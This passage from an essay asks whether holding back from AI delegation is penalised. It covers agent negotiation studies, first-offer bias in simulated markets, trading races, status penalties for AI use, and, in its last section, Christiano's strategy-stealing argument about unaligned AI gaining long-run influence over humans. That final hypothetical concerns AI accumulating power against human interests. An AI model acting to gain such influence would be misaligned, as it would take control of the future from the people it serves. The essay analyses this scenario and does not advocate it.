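In a larger experiment, the stronger model did not always get the better terms. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller bargained for up to ten rounds over the size of an order and the payment for it, and only the buyer knew how high demand would be. Among models from the same company, strength helped. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was replaced as buyer by the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer's share of the gains fell from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent against the same seller.

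Across companies, a model's general ability poorly predicted its share of the gains. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to the other companies' best models, while Google's kept 48 per cent. An owner who pays for the most capable agent may still get a poor negotiator.

More capable models reliably increased the total gains that the two sides divided. The strongest models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible gains, and the weakest group achieved 91 per cent. The weakest group also agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, which the strongest never did, so the owner of a weak agent might have done better by not trading at all.

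The stronger models also took longer to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75 for the weakest group. The division depended mostly on how much each side stood to lose by waiting. Liang and Xu told both agents what share of a deal's value each of them would keep after every further round, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the differences in shares that the experiment's design produced.

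The economist Ariel Rubinstein had explained in 1982 why waiting matters so much. Suppose two people take turns to propose how to split a sum of money. If a round's delay leaves the proposer with a fraction a of the money's value and the other person with a fraction b, the proposer can secure a share of

(1 − b) / (1 − ab)

If both bargainers keep 90 per cent of the value after each round of delay, the proposer gets 53 per cent. If the other bargainer keeps only 40 per cent, the proposer gets 94 per cent, because the other bargainer loses so much by waiting.

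So being slow isn't necessarily a weakness when two parties can deal only with each other. If Paul is selling his boat to the only collector who wants it, and the collector is leaving the country on Friday, Paul's slowness to decide will probably raise the price. But a fast agent can hold out too. Liang and Xu point out that an owner can instruct an agent to act as if delay did it little harm, even while it exchanges offers every few seconds. The best level of patience varied with the model and with whether it was buying or selling.

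Holding out for a better price is riskier when a competitor can take the trade. In the auctions of *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), agents that improved their offers only slightly were more likely to be undercut by another agent or to reach the end of the round without trading. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) had eleven leading models compete as shopkeepers for 24 customers. Their profits ranged from $266 to $2,976 and depended more on their margin per sale than on their number of sales. A model set to reason at great length earned the most, and a different model with its reasoning switched off earned the least. The shopkeepers bid in rounds, so taking longer to reason presumably didn't lose them customers.

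### Keeping the last word

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Paul's situation, which compared people who gave up the decision with people who kept it. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help. An *Advisor* suggested a move the player could accept, change or ignore. A *Coach* commented on a move the player had drafted. A *Delegate* made the move itself, and the player could not stop it. Players could also turn down the help on any turn and act alone.

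In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 per cent of the possible gains. Access to the Delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, the Advisor by 0.6 and the Coach by 2.6. Only the Delegate's effect looked larger than chance would produce, and that became doubtful once Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons.

If the effect is real, people who insisted on approving each move missed out on a gain. They often made the AI's offers more cautious or ignored them. Even so, 44 per cent said they would choose the Advisor if they played again, and only 19 per cent would choose the Delegate. Many of them evidently valued control, although the organisers had deliberately not told them how well the AI played.

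There was no sign that players earned less by acting alone. In games where the Delegate was available, players who never let it make an offer earned an average of 21.8 per cent of the possible group total, compared with 20.1 per cent for players who did use it and 17.9 per cent for players in the earlier groups without AI. The players who acted alone may have been better bargainers to begin with, and the gap between them and the earlier groups could be due to chance. But if other players' delegation had badly hurt them, we would not expect them to have earned the most.

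One reason may be that the AI tended to propose larger trades that benefited both sides. The game also protected slow players, because everybody got a turn to make an offer and nobody could jump in first, so Paul would do well in a housing market with the same rules.

Even in this game, each player had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds before a player with an Advisor could start to read its suggestion. Zhu and colleagues think this time pressure pushed people to act by hand. The researchers also decided against a somewhat stronger model because it took more than 40 seconds to reply.

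When a negotiation has a deadline, an agent can lose the whole deal through a delay that would otherwise hardly matter. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which companies with goods to ship negotiated with haulage companies. One large language model found a partner in only 2.5 per cent of its negotiations. It repeatedly hit a 90-second time limit on the single workstation that ran the experiment. A faster computer might have helped it find more partners without making it any better at bargaining.

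The same simulation shows how much an agent's success depends on how many others want the same customers. One agent, which had learned to negotiate only in isolated pairs, beat all eight rival carriers when carriers were scarce. When it had to compete for scarce shippers, it found a partner in only 16 per cent of cases, down from 62 per cent, although its negotiating skill had not changed. The prices were synthetic, and some of the researchers work for a freight technology company, but the simulation illustrates why a test with one buyer and one seller can make an agent look safer than it is.

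### First come, first served

Unlike Project Deal and the chip game, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, had no rule guaranteeing everyone a turn. It had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, each with an AI agent. A customer's agent searched a directory, messaged businesses, received proposals with prices and paid for one. Its task was to find the cheapest option that met all the customer's requirements, such as serving empanadas and having free parking. A purchase that missed any requirement was worth nothing to the customer.

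The researchers then recorded how often customers' agents chose the first, second or third proposal to arrive. The web page for Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* gives these shares for four of the models:

| Customer's agent | First proposal | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.3% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 80% | 13.3% | 6.7% |

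Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for response speed over quality. The figure is the first proposal's share divided by the third's, which is 14 for Sonnet 4.5. It is rough because each model seems to have made only about 15 choices, judging by the percentages, which are all multiples of one fifteenth. With so few choices, a single purchase can change the ratio from 14 to seven. GPT-4.1 had a much lower ratio of 4.5 when it hired contractors, choosing the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

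The phrase "over quality" also overstates what was tested. Bansal and colleagues report no trial in which they held back a better offer to see whether the agent would wait for it. If three restaurants offer much the same meal at much the same price, the customer loses nothing by taking the first offer. The ratio therefore measures how strongly agents favour early offers, not how much money or quality they would give up for one.

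Another part of the study suggests that haste did hurt customers. When the directory returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers were worse off with every model, by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted a poor early offer, but the long lists may also have confused the agents.

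A slow business suffers even if the customer loses nothing. Suppose three equally good restaurants each used to win a third of such orders. Two now let agents send quotes immediately, while the owner of the third approves every quote by hand. If all the customers use Sonnet 4.5, the third restaurant's share drops to one order in fifteen, although its food and prices haven't changed.

It is unclear whether newer models still behave like this, because later studies have mostly tested the order of options in a list. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models thousands of choices between New York hotels. Five of them, all small, picked the first hotel on the list at least 88 per cent of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, responded to what the hotels offered, though some only weakly. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers chose the first option in 56.3 per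 cent of nearly 15,000 trials, a much milder preference.

Some capable models still favour a position in the list when nothing else distinguishes the options. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) asked models to choose between two neutrally described software tools. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek chose the first in 80 to 97 per cent of trials. Claude chose it in only 21 per cent, a preference that a business could not exploit by being quick.

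These results make it less likely that capable agents ignore price and quality when they can see all the options at once, but they don't show that such agents will wait for an option they can't see yet. Many of the models in Microsoft's test had no strong preference for the top of the directory either, but they still took the first proposal that arrived. To wait, an agent must judge whether a better offer is coming. Nobody seems to have repeated the arrival-order test on 2026 models. An owner might solve much of the problem by telling the agent to collect three quotes before it pays.

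In a negotiation between two agents, making the first offer can also help, however long the agent takes to decide on it. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that the final price depended heavily on the opening offer, even with the leading models of the time.

### Races measured in millionths of a second

People have measured what happens on a stock exchange when only being first matters. Suppose the price of a share index jumps in Chicago. For an instant, traders in London still have offers at the old price. Whoever reaches the London exchange first can buy at that price, unless the trader who made the offer cancels it in time. Traders call this *latency arbitrage*. It takes no special insight, since all the fast firms see the same news and know what it means. The exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one firm gets the bargain and the others get nothing.

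Ordinary trading records leave out traders who tried to buy and failed, because a failed attempt changes nothing in the market. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, obtained every message traders sent to the London Stock Exchange on 43 days in the late summer and autumn of 2015, about 2.2 billion, including the failed attempts. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

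Trading firms raced each other an average of 537 times a day, or about once a minute, in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The winner most often beat the next firm by five to ten millionths of a second. A blink takes at least ten thousand times as long. This racing made up about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races.

The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the total is about £60 million a year in Britain and roughly $5 billion a year in the world's stock markets (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). For the worldwide figure, they assume that other exchanges work much like London's did in 2015, and they leave out bonds, currencies and other assets. The firms spend part of this money on microwave links, faster chips and office space next to the exchanges to gain a few millionths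 of a second on one another.

The penalty for being slow depends on what a trader is trying to do. Firms outside the top six made only about 20 per cent of the winning trades in races but had posted 58 per cent of the offers that the winners took. A trader who leaves offers standing and can't cancel them quickly will keep losing to faster firms. To make up for such losses, traders offer everybody slightly worse prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that this works like a tax of about 0.005 per cent on trades outside the races. They also calculate that eliminating the races through exchange rules, such as frequent batch auctions, would cut the cost of trading on demand by 17 per cent.

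An investor who takes three weeks to decide whether to buy £10,000 of shares therefore pays about 50 pence because of races between computers, even though she isn't competing in them. She probably gains from electronic trading overall, because trading costs have fallen a good deal since the 1990s, when people still handled most trades on exchange floors and at desks. Those human traders lost most of their business because they were competing to do what computers came to do faster.

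### How long an offer stays open

A simple calculation shows how other people's speed could hurt Paul in the housing market. Suppose acceptable offers for a beach house arrive at random, k of them a day on average, and the seller takes the first one. If Paul needs t days to make up his mind, the chance that the house is still for sale when he does is

e^(−kt)

When all the buyers decide at human pace, an acceptable offer might arrive once every ten days on average. Paul needs three days to decide, so he has a 74 per cent chance of finding the house still for sale. If his rivals' agents make offers arrive ten times as fast, his chance falls to 5 per cent, even if the agents are no cleverer than he is.

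If nobody else can take what Paul wants, k in the formula is zero and he gains nothing by deciding faster. This is the case with the boiler, or with a boat that only he can sell to the collector. Speed becomes an advantage when rivals want the same opportunity and one of them can get it before the slower ones have answered.

Paul can recover some of his chance without handing over the decision. An agent could alert him as soon as a suitable house comes up, read the survey and book a visit for the same afternoon. If that cut his three days to one, his chance would rise from 5 to 37 per cent. This would not help on a stock exchange, where even a one-second wait for human approval is far too long.

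Sellers also have a reason to slow things down. At human pace, a seller who wanted to compare four offers would have to wait about 40 days, which few would do. If agents bring in an offer every day, the same comparison takes four days and may well raise the price. Sellers of houses may therefore start to set deadlines of their own accord, which would protect slow buyers like Paul, though he could still lose to a buyer with more money or a better negotiator. The trader in London with an offer standing at an old price has no such reason to wait, because that trader wants to avoid the fastest buyer.

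## Does status reward delegating or doing the work oneself?

Status depends on other people's esteem, and they may refuse it for work that a machine did. Someone selling a house rarely cares who wrote the winning offer, as long as the buyer pays. But employers reading cover letters and friends reading letters of condolence do care who wrote them, because they are trying to learn something about the writer. If people always refused esteem for a machine's work, holding back from AI would win status, and the thesis that restraint is penalised mainly where ends are positional would fail for status, one of the most positional ends.

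### Cover letters that stopped working

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how doing a demanding task can reveal ability. If able people find the task easier than others do, more of them will bother to do it well, and employers can judge applicants by the result. The method fails once everyone can do the task well without effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines how this happened on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire freelancers for small jobs. Applicants name a price and write a short proposal. Galdin and Silbert collected 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they fitted the job.

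Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, applicants spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the advertisement and writing a proposal. Those who took longer wrote proposals that fit the job better and, if hired, were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation, a typical difference between applicants, helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $26.

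In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that wrote proposals with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. By the spring of 2024, proposals written with the tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Employers now valued a typical improvement in the score only as much as a $15 price cut, and the score no longer predicted how well the job would go. The time an applicant had spent still predicted this, but employers had lost their only way of seeing it.

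This loss of trust partly protects applicants who write their own proposals. Galdin and Silbert's estimates imply that a point on the scale was worth about $9.20 before ChatGPT and $3.30 in 2024. Suppose Paul still writes his own proposals, and they score at the 2021 average. He trails the average AI-written proposal by almost seven points, a gap that would have cost him $62 before ChatGPT and $22 in 2024. The first people to use such a tool probably gained a good deal, but their advantage shrank as employers came to trust proposals less.

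Paul also faces more competition. The average job drew 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards, and an application's chance of success fell by 55 per cent. AI may not be the main cause, since the later period also had many more freelancers and fewer jobs.

Galdin and Silbert isolated the effect of the proposals by modelling the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removing everything employers could learn from the writing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Average wages fell by 5 per cent, which made up for the weaker workers, so employers were hardly affected. Able workers lost out because little else showed their ability, and because they tended to need higher pay, which made it hard to compete on price.

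In that simulation, other people's use of AI hurts able freelancers, who cannot recover the loss by using it too, and helps less able ones even if they don't use it themselves. Cover letters therefore differ from the beach house, where Paul could restore even odds by hiring his own agent.

### When ability no longer shows

Recommendation letters may be losing their value in a similar way. In Wang's model, AI leads research assistants to send more strong applications for the same number of PhD places. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong and ten places go to strong applicants at random, so each has a one in two chance. If AI raises the number who look strong to 60, the chance falls to one in six, even for an assistant who did excellent work without AI.

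In the model, assistants can also use AI to produce polished routine work with little thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering". A professor who praises such work in a recommendation letter may be recommending someone who learned little from it. Professors who care about their reputation therefore pay more attention to original ideas and to work they can watch, while those who mainly want more publications hire assistants to manage the automated work. Whether an assistant benefits from doing the work personally depends partly on which kind of professor they work for.

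Qiu, Yu and Xu (2026), in *Performance Manipulation*, ask when a test can still distinguish able people from others. In their model, a contestant's expected score is the sum of points from creative work and routine work. Creative work earns more points for abler people, while routine work earns the same for everyone and becomes more productive with better AI. The judge wants the creative work but sees only the total score.

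A simplified version shows what happens as AI improves. Two candidates each have ten hours, and each spends them on whichever kind of work adds more points. An hour of creative work adds two points for the less able candidate and four for the more able one.

| Points from an hour of routine work with AI | Less able candidate | Abler candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 30 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |

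When AI is weak, the judge can tell from the scores which candidate is more able. When it is stronger, the less able candidate switches to routine work and narrows the gap. When it is stronger still, both candidates switch and the judge cannot tell them apart. If the more able candidate refused to use AI in this third row, they would score 40, finish last and lose the job. In the first two rows, they would lose nothing by refusing.

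Qiu and colleagues conclude that employers can keep their tests useful by making creative work count for more. They also find that larger rewards for the very best performers lead to more creative effort. As an example of a redesigned test, they mention a Google pilot, which favours job applicants who delegate skilfully. Applicants repair faulty software with an AI assistant, and interviewers assess how well they direct it and check its answers.

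They analysed nearly 1,500 programs from machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle. Stronger contestants used at least 50% more creative techniques than weaker ones, but about the same number of routine techniques. The competitions took place before ChatGPT was released, so this evidence supports the first row of the table but cannot be used to test the third.

The model also assumes that AI helps only with routine work. This already looks doubtful in mathematics, where AI systems now solve major open problems. If AI can do the creative part too, the judge can't find out who is skilled by making the test more creative, and will have to watch candidates work without AI.

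### What colleagues think

People sometimes think less of an AI user even when the work is just as good. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to judge them harshly for using AI at work, and others did judge AI users harshly.

In one of the experiments Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a colleague or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, so help was apparently acceptable when it came from a person. The employee's age, sex and occupation made no difference.

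In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between a candidate who used AI every day and one who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer the candidate who didn't either, and managers who used it often tended to prefer the daily user.

The kind of work mattered too. In the last experiment, AI users seemed a worse fit for tasks such as taking notes by hand, but a slightly better fit for ones such as sending personalised emails. Reif pointed out that all the participants were judging strangers from a short description. A colleague who has known Paul for ten years as a hard worker may still see him that way after he starts using an AI system.

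People who use AI can be judged less competent even when the reviewer can see the finished work. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed reviewers identical computer code and varied only the account of how an engineer had produced it. Reviewers who believed the engineer had used AI rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower, and the drop was larger for women and older workers. The lower rating can't reflect worse code, but it might still be reasonable, since code that somebody wrote alone is better evidence of their ability than code from a machine.

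People value some tasks because they show care. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people judged the use of AI much more harshly for social tasks than for practical ones such as writing code or organising a schedule. They took its use as a sign that the user cared less. If Ines has her agent write to a bereaved friend, the letter may not help her, even if it is better written than her own would have been.

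These penalties may not last. *Inspired or entitled?*, a study of how workers react to colleagues who perform better with AI, suggests that knowing who uses AI tells observers less once nearly everyone does, and that observers also respond to what the work achieves. Consistent with this, Reif and colleagues found that frequent users were less inclined to think AI users lazy. The penalty for seeming lazy should fade faster than the penalty for seeming not to care, since familiarity probably won't make a machine-written condolence letter more touching.

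### Chess after the machines won

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster. Yet people still compete for the world title, and the public still admires the winner, just as it admires sprinters even though cars are faster.

A chess player who secretly delegates to a computer can lose their status if the organisers find out. In 2019 the grandmaster Igors Rausis was caught with a phone in a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg. The International Chess Federation banned him for six years and took away his grandmaster title.

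In correspondence chess, players have days to consider each move, and the international federation allows them all to delegate the analysis to chess programs. Nearly all the games in its world championship finals now end in draws, and few people outside the game could name the champion. This resembles the third row of the table, where it is hard to tell from the scores who is better.

Directing chess programs was once a valuable skill. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament in which grandmasters could also use programs, apparently because the amateurs were better at deciding which program to trust and when. As the programs improved, human partners had less to add. The same could happen to people who are now admired for their skill in directing AI agents.

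Even a contest between humans rewards some delegation. Top chess players prepare with computer programs for months, and a player who refused would face openings that opponents had already worked out by machine. Spectators admire what the players do at the board and don't mind how they trained. Someone who wants to be a champion therefore has to prepare with AI, even if they play the game itself without it.

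### Who gets credit for a theorem?

Mathematicians have no such settled division between the game and the training. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* appeared in June 2026, and the International Mathematical Union has endorsed it. It lists among the field's values that results have specific authors, who take credit for a discovery and responsibility for its correctness. It also warns that AI models often fail to cite the human work behind their answers.

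In September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems a week before the declaration. The medallists accepted that AI could solve such problems, but objected to companies using famous problems as a benchmark because they see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week.

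When a company's AI model finds a proof, it is hard to say which person, if any, discovered it. A mathematician who only asked the model the question may get no credit, so delegating a famous problem might not earn them any status.

The dispute involves both an absolute good and a positional one. A published proof is equally useful to readers no matter who found it, and one person's use of it takes nothing from anyone else. But credit for finding it first is in fixed supply. Someone who has worked alone on a problem for ten years may lose that credit in an afternoon to someone who uses AI. This penalizes people for holding back from AI, even though they had good reason to think their patience would be rewarded.

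In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits that he too fears for his job, but argues that many public statements confuse such fears with the purpose of research. He thinks research should aim to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whoever or whatever makes the discoveries, and that nobody should preserve unsolved problems just to protect a familiar way of working.

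Juhász is right about proofs, but the medallists have a point about understanding. Nobody can understand a theorem on another person's behalf. If mathematicians gave more esteem to people who understand and explain results, and less to whoever solves a problem first, those who think slowly would lose less to machines. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of what counts as understanding have changed before, as when computers began to help with proofs. He says many mathematicians may be needed to interpret what an AI system produces, as is already true of some human proofs. In that case, much of the esteem could go to people who work closely with machines.

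Restraint is also easier for people who already have a reputation. The Next Web reports that Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist who endorsed the Leiden Declaration, thinks about his mathematics without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as far as he can. Scholze won his medal in 2018 and directs a research institute. A doctoral student who avoided AI in the same way might have fewer results to show when applying for a job. The declaration warns that the threats from AI often fall hardest on students and early-career mathematicians.

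### Paying for human hands

If people value some things because a person made them, those who keep working by hand may find more customers as machines improve. In the essay *What will be scarce?* (MIT FutureTech, 2026), the economist Alex Imas argues that something will remain scarce even when machines can make nearly everything cheaply, and that spending will move towards goods and services that people value for the human involvement in them. Before factories, he observes, buyers knew the weaver or baker, and the maker's reputation was part of what they bought, until mass production separated the product from its maker.

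His main example is Starbucks. The company spent years automating its shops to save on staff, then decided this had been a mistake, hired more baristas and went back to handwritten notes on cups. One company's change of plan is weak evidence about a whole economy, and customers who like a friendly barista may simply enjoy the conversation. But the example does show that customers may not want a service automated even when automating it is cheap.

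In earlier experiments, Imas and Kristóf Madarász found that people would pay more for an item when the experimenters had barred some other people, chosen at random, from getting it. The item was the same, so the buyers were apparently paying to have something that others wanted and could not have. An AI system can copy a picture or a song without limit, but a particular painter has only so many hours, and that painter's work can therefore stay exclusive.

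In *A world without work?*, Alfano and Maffettone (2025) imagine that everybody owns a machine that makes any product for free. A pair of Prada trainers that now costs €870 would no longer impress anyone, since anyone could have a pair. Alfano and Maffettone think people who cared about status would look for something still scarce and turn to things that take up other people's time. They expect that human work would survive even if nobody needed it to stay fed and housed.

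Human time would not be the only scarce thing left, though, because the machine cannot make more coastline or more original Van Goghs. Status seekers might compete for seafront plots and old paintings instead of handmade tables, which would do little for people who work for a living. Alfano and Maffettone also accept that some people's time would be worth much more than others'. A famous cabinetmaker might do very well while an ordinary one struggled to find buyers.

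Moreover, the buyer still needs money to gain this kind of status. Ines could let agents run her business all week and spend the profits on a table that took a cabinetmaker three months to make. Her guests would admire the table without asking how she earned the money for it. Ines would then gain status by delegating her work to AI, even though the cabinetmaker gained both status and income by holding back from it.

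### Help that nobody can see

When people reward human work but cannot recognise it, others have a reason to imitate it. Alfano and Maffettone mention shirtmakers who will embroider a customer's initials on a factory-made shirt so that it looks handmade. The same incentive exists for letters, essays and job applications, where people who hide their use of AI can benefit from it without the social penalty. In Reif and colleagues' first experiment, people who imagined using AI at work said they would be less willing to tell others about it.

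Undeclared help from a machine also harms people who don't use it. Suppose a reader would give a letter 100 points of esteem if the writer composed it and 40 if a machine did, but can't tell which is which. If the reader believes that 80 per cent of letters are the writer's own work, each letter earns 88 points. If the reader comes to believe that only 10 per cent are, each earns 46. Ines, who has a machine write her letters, then gets the same 46 points as Paul, who spends his evening writing his own. Paul has lost 42 points because of what other people do.

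Secret help is less worthwhile if others have a fair chance of finding out. Suppose it saves a person effort worth 10, but exposure would lose them standing worth 200. They gain on average only if the chance of exposure is below 5 per cent. A chess player at a supervised board may face a higher risk, while a freelancer who clicks a button to write a proposal faces almost none.

Some people would rely on disclosure instead. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that mathematical journals and conferences should require authors to describe in detail how they used AI. Kretschmer does this at the top of the essay, saying that he used GPT-5.6 Sol for tasks such as checking facts and finding words he could only half remember, but that all the writing is human. Such a statement lets readers admire the part the author did. But it is useful only if they believe it, and authors with the most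 to hide have the least reason to be truthful. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, looked for these statements in every new paper in two branches of mathematics during one week in September. That method can't count authors who use AI without saying so.

### When delegating pays in esteem

Whether delegation raises or lowers a person's standing depends mainly on what the judges admire and what they can see.

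| Judges admire | They can see who delegated | They cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| A good result | Delegating earns status while rivals hold back | The same |
| The person's own skill or care | Delegating loses status | Delegating earns status until judges grow suspicious |

In the top row, the competition for esteem works like the contest for the beach house, and Paul is penalised for holding back from AI. Managers who use AI often and hire for digital tasks seem to judge this way.

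Someone who holds back from AI is best off in the lower left of the table, with the chess champion and the friend who writes a condolence letter personally. For this kind of work, a rival who openly hands the task to a machine drops out of the competition. If enough of his rivals did so, Paul could rise in people's esteem without improving. The thesis fails for this kind of status, although he may still need AI to prepare.

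The lower right is hardest for Paul, because judges want what he offers but can't tell he is offering it. Delegating helps Ines at first. Once the judges grow suspicious, her standing is little better than his, but she still saves the effort. Paul's best hope is to show his work in a form others can check, such as by asking for a live interview or letting a customer watch him in the workshop. That takes time and may cost him money, and it won't help if the judge has 63 applications to read.

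Whether status rewards delegating a task or doing it oneself can also change. A manager who starts to use AI may stop caring whether a report is an employee's own work, while an employer who no longer trusts cover letters may begin to test people in person. Slow and careful workers benefit only from the employer's change.

Being admired for unaided work does little to help someone get other positional goods. The seller of a beach house accepts the better offer, however the buyer got the money. Paul could be the most admired cabinetmaker in town and still lose the house to Ines, unless his admirers pay enough for his tables that he can match her bid.

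## Does rivalry for position decide who shapes the long-run future?

When Paul loses the beach house, he loses a place to swim. If people who decide slowly kept losing such contests, they could eventually also lose their say over laws, armies and what humanity does in the very long run. That kind of power is harder to do without than a house, because whoever has it can change the rules for everyone else.

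### Copying a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether people could keep control of the future while sharing the world with AI that does not serve them. He supposed that such unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the rest. One might hope that humans would then decide how to use 99 per cent of the universe. Jessica Taylor, another researcher, had argued for this by symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, the groups and the AI all end up with equal influence.

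The argument relies on what Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It holds that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size can do something equivalent and gain about as much *flexible influence*, meaning resources or power they can decide how to use later. Money is the simplest example. An aligned AI, one that does what its owners want, can run the same business as an unaligned one and give the profits to its owners, who can decide later how to spend them.

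Christiano thinks our choices hardly affect the total resources available in the universe, because the stars change over billions of years and our decisions speed up or delay space settlement by only decades. Bostrom used similar timescales to argue that delay matters less than safety. But if the total is almost fixed, then apart from causing extinction, people mostly affect the distant future by changing whose preferences shape it. This influence is positional, because one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. Humanity would lose very little by spending a century on slow discussion if nobody else wanted the stars, but it could lose nearly all of them if a rival claimed them during that time.

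Large groups can copy more strategies than small ones can. If a minority gains by dealing mainly with people who share its values, the majority can do the same, but the minority can't copy the advantage of having more allies. The assumption therefore gives little reassurance to a small community facing a large bloc.

### Spending on the present

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and thinks the most important is that people may not learn to align AI at all. The eleventh is the most relevant to restraint. People care about much besides the distant future, so they might devote only a tenth of their resources to influencing it, while the AI devotes everything. If humans start with 99 units of resources and the AI with one, the humans invest 9.9 units and the AI invests one. The AI then ends up with about 9 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent. A human dynasty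 that saved everything would gain influence relative to other families in the same way.

Christiano calls this a one-time advantage. The humans start with 9.9 times as much devoted to the long run as the AI has, and they can copy its investments from then on, so the ratio stays the same however long the contest lasts. A majority could even take the advantage back by taxing savers. A 90 per cent tax on everybody's savings, spent on the humans' own long-run aims, would cut the AI's share to just under 1 per cent.

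Slow investing is more dangerous than spending. Suppose the AI's holdings grow by 10 per cent a year, while the humans' grow by only 4 per cent because people insist on approving every investment. The AI would go from 1 per cent of the total to half in about 82 years, even if the humans saved everything they earned. If the AI's holdings grew by 5 per cent instead, it would take about 480 years, which is still very short compared with the lifetimes of stars. Christiano's argument is reassuring about spending some wealth now, but not about caution that makes the rest grow more slowly.

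In a comment on Christiano's essay, the computer engineer Wei Dai called the treatment of long-term preferences "too glib". Dai suggested that people who had thought for long enough might wish they had given the distant future far more weight. If so, spending nine tenths on the present would be a mistake, and even a one-time advantage for the AI could destroy much of the universe's potential value. Dai also argued that an AI that defers to its owner's wishes will defer to the owner's mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit.

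Christiano replied that he had in mind broad wishes such as "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", which leave the business decisions to the AI. Dai thought Christiano was switching between two meanings, a narrow one when arguing that the AI would be safe and a broad one when arguing that it could compete. But Christiano shared the worry that people might misjudge the long run, and added that some might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

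Dai's first objection is strongest against people who are still deciding how much the future matters, since they can't yet know how much they will want to have saved. They can protect themselves by saving more than they now feel inclined to. They give up some comfort by doing so, but they can still spend the money later if they decide that the present matters more.

### Letting AI compete while people think

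In 2021 Christiano proposed a way for people to take their time without losing influence. He distinguished *deliberation*, in which people work out what they want, learn from one another and settle disagreements, from *competition*, which includes making money, running election campaigns and fighting wars. Competition pushes people to rely on whichever AI is available first, even if they would rather wait to deliberate with one whose judgment they trust. To decouple the two, Christiano would have aligned AI compete on people's behalf and keep them safe while they thought at their own pace. They would later tell it how to use whatever it had gained.

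A complete pause in competition would also give people time to think, but countries would have to halt any economic growth that could put one of them ahead. Decoupling is less demanding, because each side only needs an AI it can trust to compete on its behalf. This is a form of partial restraint, since people delegate the competition but still decide what goals to pursue. It works better when people are competing for influence they can use in many ways than when they are competing for particular things. An AI agent could make Paul rich enough to buy any house in town while he spends ten years deciding where to live, but the beach house will have been sold by then.

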